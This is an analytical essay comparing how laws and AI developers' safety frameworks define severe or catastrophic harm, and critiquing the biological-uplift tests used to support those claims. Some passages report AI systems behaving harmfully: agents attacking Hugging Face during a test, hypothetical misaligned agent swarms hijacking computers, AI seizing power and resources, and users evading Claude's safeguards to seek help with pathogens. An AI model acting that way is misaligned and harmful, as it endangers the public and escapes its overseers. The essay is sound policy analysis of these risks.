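- **Medium:** some help for an expert with a known weapon.
- **High:** meaningful help for an expert with a new weapon, or for someone with, say, a science degree with a known one.
- **Critical:** meaningful help for an expert with a "highly dangerous" new weapon, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one.

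The only reference to the size of the harm is "highly dangerous", which applies only to new weapons. A known weapon counts regardless of how many people it could kill. Microsoft's Critical level closely resembles OpenAI's 2023 version.

Amazon sets its Critical Capability Thresholds at capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". The phrase does not separate how bad an outcome would be from how likely it is. "Public safety" suggests harm to people, so a software failure that cost billions but hurt nobody might not count.

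xAI, which makes the Grok models, divides its framework between malicious use and loss of control. METR's comparison notes that xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely on quantitative benchmarks more than most developers do. A benchmark score can be precise without implying any particular number of victims. Magic also describes the weapon it is worried about. A model crosses its threshold if it enables a non-expert to make "a viable pandemic agent", which leaves out anthrax and every chemical weapon. That wording gives no death toll, but it gives a much better idea of the scale than "severe" does.

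In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while developers should suspend development or release of a red one. Because the colours describe what a developer should do, matching "red" with another developer's "critical" requires comparing the capabilities that trigger each label.

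### The laws and six developers compared

| Text | Term | Size of harm | Wording for risk or contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Foreseeable and material risk |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Unreasonable risk |
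| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million | Unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Significant impact on the European market | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Meaningful increase in risk |
| Anthropic's policy on novel weapons | Catastrophic harm | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Potential for harm |
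| Google, critical level | Severe harm | No figure | Heightened risk |
| Google, tracked CBRN level | Significant harm | No figure, but less than severe | Material risk |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcome | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" | Substantial contribution |
| Microsoft, CBRN | Critical | "Highly dangerous", for new weapons only | Meaningful help, or much lower barriers |
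| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | "Severe public safety risks" | Could cause |

The last column contains no numbers. Even the texts that give an exact number of victims describe the probability only with words such as "material" and "meaningful", so two people could agree on the size of a possible attack and still disagree about whether the rule applies.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI (2025) looked for this missing information in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, expressed as both a probability and a severity. For example, a company might commit to keeping the yearly chance that its model contributes to 1,000 deaths below one in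 100,000. Aircraft designers already do this, aiming to keep the chance of any failure that would cause a crash below about one in a billion for each hour of flight.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any rival on each criterion would score 54% overall. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance, because companies have relatively little good practice to copy from one another in that area.

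These scores measure what the documents contain, not how the companies behave. The grading also involved judgment, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had helped write the standard behind the criteria. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all revised their policies since the study. But Google's and Meta's new versions still set no numerical limit on the probability of severe or catastrophic harm, so they would probably score little better on risk tolerance.

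If a company doesn't state its risk tolerance, outsiders have to use its choice of safeguards to infer how much risk it accepts. Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Each company could point to the weakest safeguards on the market and call its own contribution to the risk small. This concern applies to Google, which is willing to consider what rivals have already released.

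### Three events under four definitions

Applying the definitions to three events shows which of their elements matter most. The first two are real attacks, the anthrax letters of 2001 and the Tokyo sarin attack of 1995, with the added assumption that an AI model gave the attackers expert-level help. The third is a hypothetical pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 that began with a deliberate release, also with a model's help.

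| Definition | Anthrax letters | Tokyo sarin attack | COVID-scale pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Probably | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first passed | No | Depends which injuries are "serious" | Yes |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's novel-weapons footnote | No | No | Yes for scale, but the threshold also requires a new weapon |

The anthrax letters infected 22 people. They would fall below California's threshold for deaths and injuries even if every survivor counted as seriously injured, whether the two mailings were treated as one incident or two. The clean-up cost about $320 million, less than a third of the financial threshold. However, SB 53 is about foreseeable risk, and the developer of a model that could help someone prepare anthrax could not assume that the next attack would infect only 22 people.

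The sarin attack is much harder to classify. It killed 13 or 14 people and, according to common accounts, severely injured about 50. The total of a little over 60 exceeds SB 53's figure if a court would count the injuries doctors considered severe as serious. The attack would reach New York's original threshold of 100 only if some of the many people with temporary eye problems also counted as seriously injured. It falls far short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition because few of the people who sought care were gravely hurt.

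The single-incident rule could also change the result in California. The attackers released sarin on five trains during the same rush hour. A court would probably treat that as one incident, but if it counted five, perhaps none would have more than 50 victims. New York's original bill had no such rule. A developer could also argue that its model contributed little to the attack, because Aum Shinrikyo employed trained chemists who already knew most of the information from its model. If a court accepted this, the harm would fall outside both state definitions, whatever the number of victims.

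Anthropic's threshold would exclude the sarin attack on two grounds, since the harm was far smaller than COVID-19's and sarin is a known agent. If the attackers in the imagined pandemic had used smallpox, the consequences might match COVID-19's, but the weapon would not be new. Anthropic would then have to consider it under its other threshold, for non-novel weapons, which has no comparison with COVID-19. It is unclear how far below 7 million deaths a pandemic could fall and still be "comparable".

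The pandemic's death toll is many thousands of times higher than both state thresholds, but the pandemic qualifies only because the example assumes a weapon. Suppose a scientist working on a vaccine used a model to alter a virus, and the virus escaped from the laboratory by accident. SB 53's list of incident types doesn't cover this accident, so 7 million deaths could fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. New York's original definition had a similar limit. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such limit and would include the accident.

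### What "critical" means from one text to the next

Under the wording that METR quotes, Microsoft would rate a model Critical if it could guide someone with no scientific training through making a known chemical weapon. OpenAI would rate the same model High. Google would place it at the critical level if the likely attacks were severe, but only at the tracked level if they were significant. Meta would rate it High, unless the danger arose before release or Meta could find no way to reduce it.

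In each framework, a model at a "critical" level is too dangerous to release without special safeguards. But Google's critical level is the main threshold at which Google must justify a release, so it works more like OpenAI's High. OpenAI's Critical also requires safeguards during development. A Google model at a critical level is therefore not necessarily as dangerous as an OpenAI model rated Critical, and it doesn't face the same restrictions.

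The companies also measure a model's help against different starting points. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. The starting point for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold includes the best AI models of 2023. If a 2023 chatbot could already give a piece of advice, that advice may count as extra help at OpenAI and Google but not under Anthropic's threshold. Meta leaves out general-purpose AI when deciding whether an outcome is new, but its uplift experiments compare people who have the model with people who have "existing AI models". A developer could give the same model a higher or lower rating just by changing the starting point.

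In legislation, "critical" describes events rather than models. In SB 1047 and New York's original bill, a "critical harm" was the damage itself, and a model's test results could only be evidence of the risk. A "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53 can be much smaller, involving a single injury, even if the developer has never rated the model critical for any risk.

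## What scale of harm do advocates and their critics talk about?

Campaigners, executives and commentators don't have to define their terms, even vaguely, as legislators and companies do. The harms they talk about range from a cyberattack that costs $500 million to the death of every human being. They also talk about two different dangers. One is misuse, where a person uses an AI model to help them hurt others. The other is loss of control, where an AI system does harm that nobody chose, because it pursues aims its developers never intended and they can't stop it. Readers can't tell which danger a speaker means from the weapon alone, since either a terrorist or an AI system that had escaped control might release a virus.

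### Extinction

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how AI would cause it.

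The statement uses pandemics as a comparison, but a loose one, because reported COVID-19 deaths amount to fewer than one in a thousand people. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, used COVID-19 as an example of being unprepared. He listed malicious use among AI's immediate risks and treated the threat to human existence as a matter for future systems, so anyone who cites the statement as a warning about AI-made germs is misreading it. The press release's headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which goes further than the statement, since people can give two dangers the same priority without thinking they are the same size.

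Extinction claims reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Both were talking about loss of control. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that such views were already common. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5–10%, depending on the wording, and the average was 15–20%.

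These percentages don't all refer to the same event. The survey also covered outcomes about as bad as extinction, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers also change when people repeat them. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wrote that one researcher had put the chance of humanity being wiped out by 2030 at over 10%. If she meant Hubinger, she shortened his timeframe from ten years to about four, perhaps because Coxon had written of "the end of the decade" without giving a percentage.

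Campaigners who expect extinction from loss of control often don't say what weapon an AI system would use. This frustrates critics, but it follows from the campaigners' argument. Power and resources are useful for almost any aim, so the campaigners expect an AI system far more capable than people to take both. If they are right, the death toll doesn't depend much on the method, so showing that one kind of virus is hard to make won't change their minds. They disagree with sceptics about whether anyone will build such a system and whether its developers could control its aims.

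### Millions of deaths from misuse

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses misuse and loss of control separately in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. On misuse, he argues that people able to make a biological weapon have rarely wanted to use one, and that AI could end this by guiding a "disturbed loner" through work that now takes a trained virologist. He sees a "serious risk" that someone will carry out a major attack, and thinks casualties could reach "the millions or more". Casualties can include the injured, but elsewhere in the chapter he writes of killing millions.

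Amodei adds several qualifications. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, and he reaches his "serious risk" by adding up small chances across millions of people and a few years. Near the start of the essay, he writes that he doesn't mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". These qualifications tend to be left out. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quoted his line about millions while reporting that Claude models had helped "in small ways" with chemical weapons work during tests, although his figure came from a discussion of biology.

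Amodei does not say which agent would kill millions, and he deliberately leaves out details that might help an attacker. The past attacks he cites include the anthrax letters and the Tokyo sarin attack, and he acknowledges that none used a contagious agent. His worst case is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. Existing enzymes might not be able to break them down, so they could spread unchecked and, at the extreme, destroy all life on Earth. He says this would take AI far more capable than any that existed in January.

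*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, gives much more specific estimates for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Luca Righetti estimates 2.5 million deaths if the outbreak takes off, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He then supposes that AI helps with planning attacks and enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Without new safeguards, he estimates, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.6%. All these estimates are highly uncertain, and Righetti's own range for the 1.0% runs from 0.15% to about 13%, but they are explicit enough for readers to dispute individual numbers.

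Other researchers name a biological agent but give no death toll. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They chose polio as a test case for other viruses. They also dispute the common view that such work requires skills people can learn only by practice, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself to make explosives for a 2011 attack.

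RAND warns of "catastrophic outcomes" in its summary of the paper but doesn't say how large they would be. Neither example shows this either. The Norwegian's bomb killed eight people, and polio is a poor guide to the harm a new epidemic might do, because most people are vaccinated and most infections cause no symptoms. The paper is evidence about who might be able to make a virus, so an estimate of deaths has to come from another source. In the June 2025 version, Brent and McKelvey had already warned that it might be too late for better tests to make a difference.

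Few people talk about attacks that would kill hundreds or thousands, although California's threshold of 50 and OpenAI's "thousands" both concern far less harm than a pandemic would cause. David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit that works on long-term risks, is an exception. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says that Aum Shinrikyo failed to work out where and how to release its sarin. According to the article, the cult could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, if it had turned the liquid into an aerosol as planned. An AI model that was good at logistics might have corrected the mistake.

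### How Amodei's emphasis changed in 2026

In January, Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency rules and wait for stronger evidence of danger before taking stronger measures. By September he thought AI companies had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

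He still lists bioterrorism among AI's risks, but he changed his mind mainly because of loss of control, and he expressed the damage in dollars. In January he had written that cyberattacks were much less likely than biological attacks to kill people. His call for a slowdown is therefore not a sign that he now expects more deaths from biological weapons.

Some critics think Amodei is still too mild. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei wrote "autonomy" in the January essay when he should have written that everyone might die. The table shows how much the main claims differ.

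| Who | Danger | Agent or method | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Not specified | None | Extinction | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Loss of control | None | Death of all humans | Above 10% within a decade |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Misuse | Biological, not named | "Millions or more" casualties | "Serious risk" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Loss of control | Hijacked computers | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "Could" happen within 6–12 months |
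| Righetti, 2025 | Misuse | Engineered virus | 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off | 1.0% a year in his AI scenario |
| Brent and McKelvey, in RAND's summary | Misuse | Poliovirus, as a test case | "Catastrophic outcomes" | None |

### Warnings that give no number

Journalists and campaigners often don't specify the size of the harm. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) describes a bad actor using an AI-enabled weapon to cause "mass casualties around the world". "Around the world" suggests a contagious disease, but the toll could be ten thousand or a hundred million. The training organisation BlueDot refers to pandemics in the title of *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), though it concedes that few people have both the ability and the motive to cause mass casualties. An online post, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them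 better*, sets out an argument about a "100% fatal super-plague" that wipes out humanity, though no known virus behaves like that.

There can be good reasons for not naming a pathogen. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a New York Times investigation in which a chatbot explained how to make "an infamous pathogen" resist treatment and how to release it on public transport. Printing the name would have helped an imitator, but that is no reason to leave out the scale of harm, because "probably hundreds of deaths" gives an attacker nothing useful.

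Sometimes the omission hides what kind of harm is possible. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users concealed their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing "pathogens or toxins", and that the disclosure added to the debate about slowing AI. Some pathogens spread from person to person but toxins don't, so if all five requests involved toxins, they would be worrying but would be little evidence of pandemic risk.

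### What supporters said about the California bills

Supporters of SB 1047 used language close to that of the 2023 extinction statement, which gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of societal-scale risks. Their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said developers would have to prevent "societal-scale catastrophes". Its examples included cyberattacks and autonomous crime that caused $500 million in damage, only slightly more than the trading firm Knight Capital lost through its own software in 2012. It also listed the use of AI to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but gave no number of victims.

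The same campaigners wrote that these were "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess" and might arrive within a couple of years. That estimate now looks about right for cyberattacks, given OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra.

The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* stated the bill's thresholds of more than 50 people and $1 billion, so readers could see that "catastrophic risk" in the bill meant something far smaller than the extinction the center warned of in its 2023 statement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) left the figures out when it argued in 2025 that SB 53 was too weak to serve as a federal standard. It explained catastrophic risks by type (weapons attacks, autonomous crime and loss of control). Its main complaint was that the bill would not require a company that found such a risk to reduce it.

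Critics can fairly ask why people who fear millions of deaths support a threshold of 50. Supporters can rightly answer that a law's minimum is not a forecast. A health department that makes hospitals report any cluster of three measles cases doesn't expect outbreaks to stop at three. It wants to hear about an outbreak before anyone knows how large it will be. But by the same reasoning, the passage of SB 53 is no evidence that legislators expected a pandemic, and supporters who cite the law as official recognition of extinction risk are claiming too much.

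### Is the evidence too thin?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough case for doubt in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed studies of chatbots that could help people plan attacks and specialised biological tools that could help them design agents. They concluded that popular concerns were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". In one early study, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers suggested that AI would make "pandemic-class agents widely accessible". The study had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies by RAND and OpenAI included one, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

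Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that after planning, an attacker still has to obtain materials and make, test and release the agent. They knew of no study that measured how better information affected those later steps. They did not claim that the risk was zero or would stay low. They recommended that researchers analyse the whole chain of steps, and that policy aim for more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm and better ways to test those accounts.

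Their review is now two years old, and the models it covered are obsolete. Since then, OpenAI's o3 has outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In October 2025, however, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested". In early 2026 Transformer reported on a trial in which a model from mid-2025 gave 153 novices no significant advantage over the internet on laboratory tasks. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from. That makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people.

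Claus Wilke, who designs proteins with computers, doubts both the likelihood and the size of the harm. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw (2026) summarises his view that physics and biology make it unlikely that a designed virus could be both highly lethal and highly contagious. This is a serious objection to the super-plague, but a much weaker one to the claim about millions of deaths. COVID-19 killed millions even though it killed only a small share of those it infected, and smallpox, a natural virus, spread well and killed about three in ten.

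Amodei replies that sceptics keep retreating, first saying that AI added nothing to a Google search and later that it couldn't help with the whole process. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. That is hard to reconcile with the novice trial unless the two measured different things, and doubling a very small chance still leaves a small one. He thinks the best objection is one he seldom hears, that disturbed people may not want to spend months on a weapon that could infect them too. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because one person with the motive would be enough.

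Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that defences should be built before the evidence becomes undeniable, because the final proof would be a successful attack. This is a good argument for precautions with modest costs, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a forecast of a thousand deaths and one of ten million. That choice needs the kind of evidence Peppin and colleagues found missing.

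### Do extreme scenarios crowd out likelier harms?

Other critics are more concerned with what people neglect while discussing the worst case than with whether it is possible. Jetelina asked whether talk of doom might distract from how AI companies amass wealth and power and use natural resources, or be hype before a stock market listing. She thought the truth was probably "somewhere in the middle". In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) compared the warnings to earlier fears about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and asked whether they were overblown. Belshaw, following Wilke, would rather see effort go into preventing outbreaks of existing diseases such as measles.

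The criticism is strongest when the emphasis on extreme events shapes the law. SB 53's single-incident rule, for example, excludes harm that builds up slowly. A legislature can pass a second law to cover such harm, but it has limited time, and a governor who has just signed an AI safety bill may feel little pressure to sign another.

Hendrycks answered this objection in 2023 by saying that society must both deal with present harms and prepare for extinction risks. His answer doesn't settle who gets the money. In biology, though, the two sides often want the same things. Manheim told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI, and Batalis agreed that basic gaps in biosecurity deserve attention first. One gap is that US law doesn't require companies that make synthetic DNA to check whether customers are ordering parts of a dangerous pathogen.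 Amodei, who fears millions of deaths, also wants mandatory checks. He cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

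## Do developers' tests measure how many people could die?

Much of the dispute over whether AI makes deadly attacks more likely is about test results. Developers give their models biology exams, have experts question them, and compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. These tests measure what a model knows or how useful it is, so any estimate of deaths comes from another source.

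### From a test score to a severity label

A developer usually takes three steps before describing a model as a severe or catastrophic risk. First, it tests the model, or people using it, on a substitute for weapons work, such as answering questions about viruses or writing a plan. Staff then judge from the scores and other evidence whether the model has reached a capability threshold, or at least whether they can't rule that out. Finally, they link the threshold to an amount of harm using a threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and what would follow.

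In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI calls its tests "proxies". A low score can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but passing a test "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". OpenAI therefore also considers questioning by experts and evaluations by outside organisations, and makes a "holistic judgment".

Developers could use a casualty figure at any of the three steps, but their published reports seldom show them doing so. A developer could test only for help with weapons able to kill more than, say, 1,000 people. It could set the pass mark by working out how much more often attackers would have to succeed to cause a given number of extra deaths. Or it could state in the threat model how many people it expects a successful attack to kill.

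In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used history to judge how much harm an attack could cause. It reasoned that an effective attack with a pathogen is "clearly a catastrophic risk" because pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes on record, and it cited estimates that COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars. It also acknowledged that past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists were rare and had "limited casualties". These observations did not come from testing Claude and do not depend on its test results.

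### Anthropic's planning trial

One trial in the same report scored written plans, which is far from estimating a death toll. Anthropic gave people two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic said it used the internet for comparison because it is the easiest alternative for people to get. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

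The trial was small, with groups of 8 to 10 contractors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute recorded no such trial for the other six developers it compared, although OpenAI had published a similar study of an older model.

The internet-only group scored 25%, and the people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times as high. The threshold was 2.8 times. The ratios for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 1.53 and 1.70. Every participant's plan had critical failures.

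Anthropic reprinted these 2025 results in February 2026 because it had not repeated the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. It saves such expensive trials for less capable models, where the necessary safeguards are less obvious. More capable models get the stronger safeguards because they are at least as capable as Opus 4.

The trial is reasonable evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, and weaker evidence about how much it helped. Reaching the threshold ratio of 2.8 would have required a score of 70%. Anthropic gives the result as 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That range includes 70%, so nobody could be confident that the model was below the threshold.

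The ratio compares the plans' scores, so it doesn't mean that attackers with Claude would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed. A rubric gives marks for each part of a plan, so a plan that gets nine out of ten necessary steps right might earn 90% of the marks and still fail. If every plan in both groups has a fatal error, anyone who follows one exactly will fail, with or without Claude. A real attacker might notice the error and fix it, perhaps with the model's help. Anthropic expects a serious attempt to take months and dozens of questions, so a two-day exercise could understate the danger as well as overstate it.

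Deloitte graded the steps for acquiring a weapon, not the effects of using one, and the published results don't estimate how many people the planned weapons would kill. A score of 63% could correspond to an attack that kills five people, as the anthrax letters did, or to a pandemic.

### What tests of newer models have found

In 2026 Anthropic gave harder tasks to better-qualified people. To test its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of users in April, the company asked biologists with PhDs to write complete instructions for a difficult piece of virus work. Graders checked each set of instructions for 18 kinds of flaw, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

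The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their instructions, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. The best set of instructions still had two. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and it cautioned that even perfect instructions would be hard to carry out. People who used an older model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6, fewer than with Opus 4.6. They had an extra day to use their 16 hours, but the result also suggests that tests with groups this small can't rank models reliably.

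Another of Anthropic's tests specified the size of the harm. More than a dozen experts worked through imagined attacks with Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided before the test that the biological attacks had to be significantly worse than COVID-19 and the chemical ones had to cause more than 3,000 casualties, which it describes as exceeding the worst known terrorist attacks. (It probably meant deaths, since the September 11 attacks exceed that figure once the injured are counted.) The experts rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. The experts did not estimate how likely such an attack was or how many people it would kill.

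All of these were tests of planning, knowledge or advice. In early 2025 it was unclear whether novices could use the models' knowledge in the laboratory, as a co-author of the Active Site trial explained in a post for METR (2026). In that laboratory trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices gained no significant advantage from AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. About half had the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

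This result doesn't rule out that AI helps. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

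The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution that their results are not an estimate of the worst case.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice was a bigger problem than it had seemed. In one task, 60 people with AI requested materials, but only 29 of them ended up using a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so lack of practical skill may have been a smaller obstacle than the overall results suggested. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift.

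Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers call this 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%, so their figure appears to be a ratio of odds. On one long task, people with AI did no better than people without it. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it.

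Neither the computer tests nor the laboratory trial measures deaths, and the uplift they do measure depends heavily on the task used as a substitute. A developer that relied on computer tests would probably report a large effect, while one that relied on the laboratory trial would report a small and uncertain one.

### "Cannot rule out" is different from "has shown"

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its stronger ASL-3 safeguards even though the planning trial result was below the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its wider evidence, and says it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for the safeguards. When it released the model, it called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

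A company that can't rule out a dangerous capability lacks good evidence that the capability is absent, but it hasn't necessarily shown that the model has it. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help to a novice attacker, while one that answers them well may or may not be.

A company that says it "cannot rule out" a capability might think the capability is 10% or 80% likely, and it rarely says which. Whether it can rule one out also depends on the quality of its tests. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on a set of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 22%. Anthropic reports that the model did so well on many of its most objective tests that they are no longer very informative, so the company relies more on trends and opinions. Once every new model passes a test, developers can't use it to rule out a capability, and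 two models can get the same "cannot rule out" verdict even if one is far more dangerous.

Anthropic's wording has become firmer as its models have improved. In April it found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons. In June it wrote of the next version, Claude Mythos 5, that "we treat the model as having" the capability. Even this describes only how the company acts, which may be out of caution. For novel weapons, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, and in a review MCNAIR pointed out how much that assessment depends on tests that require people.

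Anthropic's overall risk ratings can also change without any new estimate of deaths. In February the company rated the risk from non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible". According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it has since raised the rating, though no higher than "low", after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters. The protections had been weaker than Anthropic thought, which made an attack somewhat more likely but didn't increase the number of people it could kill.

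### Why developers rely on these tests

No company can safely or legally ask novices to build a biological weapon to find out whether its model enables them to do so. Anthropic says its test results are hard to apply to the real world because it has to test skills that only resemble the dangerous ones, it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much depends on know-how that people can learn only through practice.

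Developers also want safeguards in place before anyone is hurt. Anthropic says a biological attack might come without warning and defences against one are hard to build. OpenAI says users may find better ways to get results from a model after its release, so it treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

These are good reasons to use proxies and act on incomplete evidence, but not to leave the assumed number of deaths out of a threat model. In its February report, Anthropic cites Righetti's analysis, which converts test results into expected deaths, when it says AI could make attacks materially more likely. But its threat model for non-novel weapons doesn't use his death toll or give another one.

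If Anthropic is worried that a published figure would look more certain than it is, it could reduce that problem by giving a rough range, such as tens, thousands or millions of deaths. It came close to doing so when it set its chemical scenarios above 3,000 casualties.

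## How does a claim about a small attack come to carry the weight of a pandemic?

When a developer announces that its model might help someone make a weapon but doesn't estimate how many people the weapon would kill, readers have to supply a figure, and many think of COVID-19. Loose wording is usually what turns a claim about a small attack into one about a pandemic; hardly anyone argues outright that a poisoning with a dozen victims is comparable to a pandemic. People can pass on the larger claim without noticing that it differs from the one they read.

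### One word, several definitions

In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that researchers had defined "catastrophic" as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The article placed help with building chemical or biological weapons "squarely inside" that category. California's SB 53 uses the same word for harm to more than 50 people. If a developer told California that its model posed a catastrophic risk, in the legal sense, because it could help someone poison 60 people, a reader who had learned the word from Axios would think the company meant a million deaths.

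Even the death and damage thresholds in the researchers' definition represent very different levels of severity. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage but killed fewer than 2,000 people. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 or 14 people, so a writer who puts chemical weapons in a category that starts at a million deaths needs to explain how they could kill that many.

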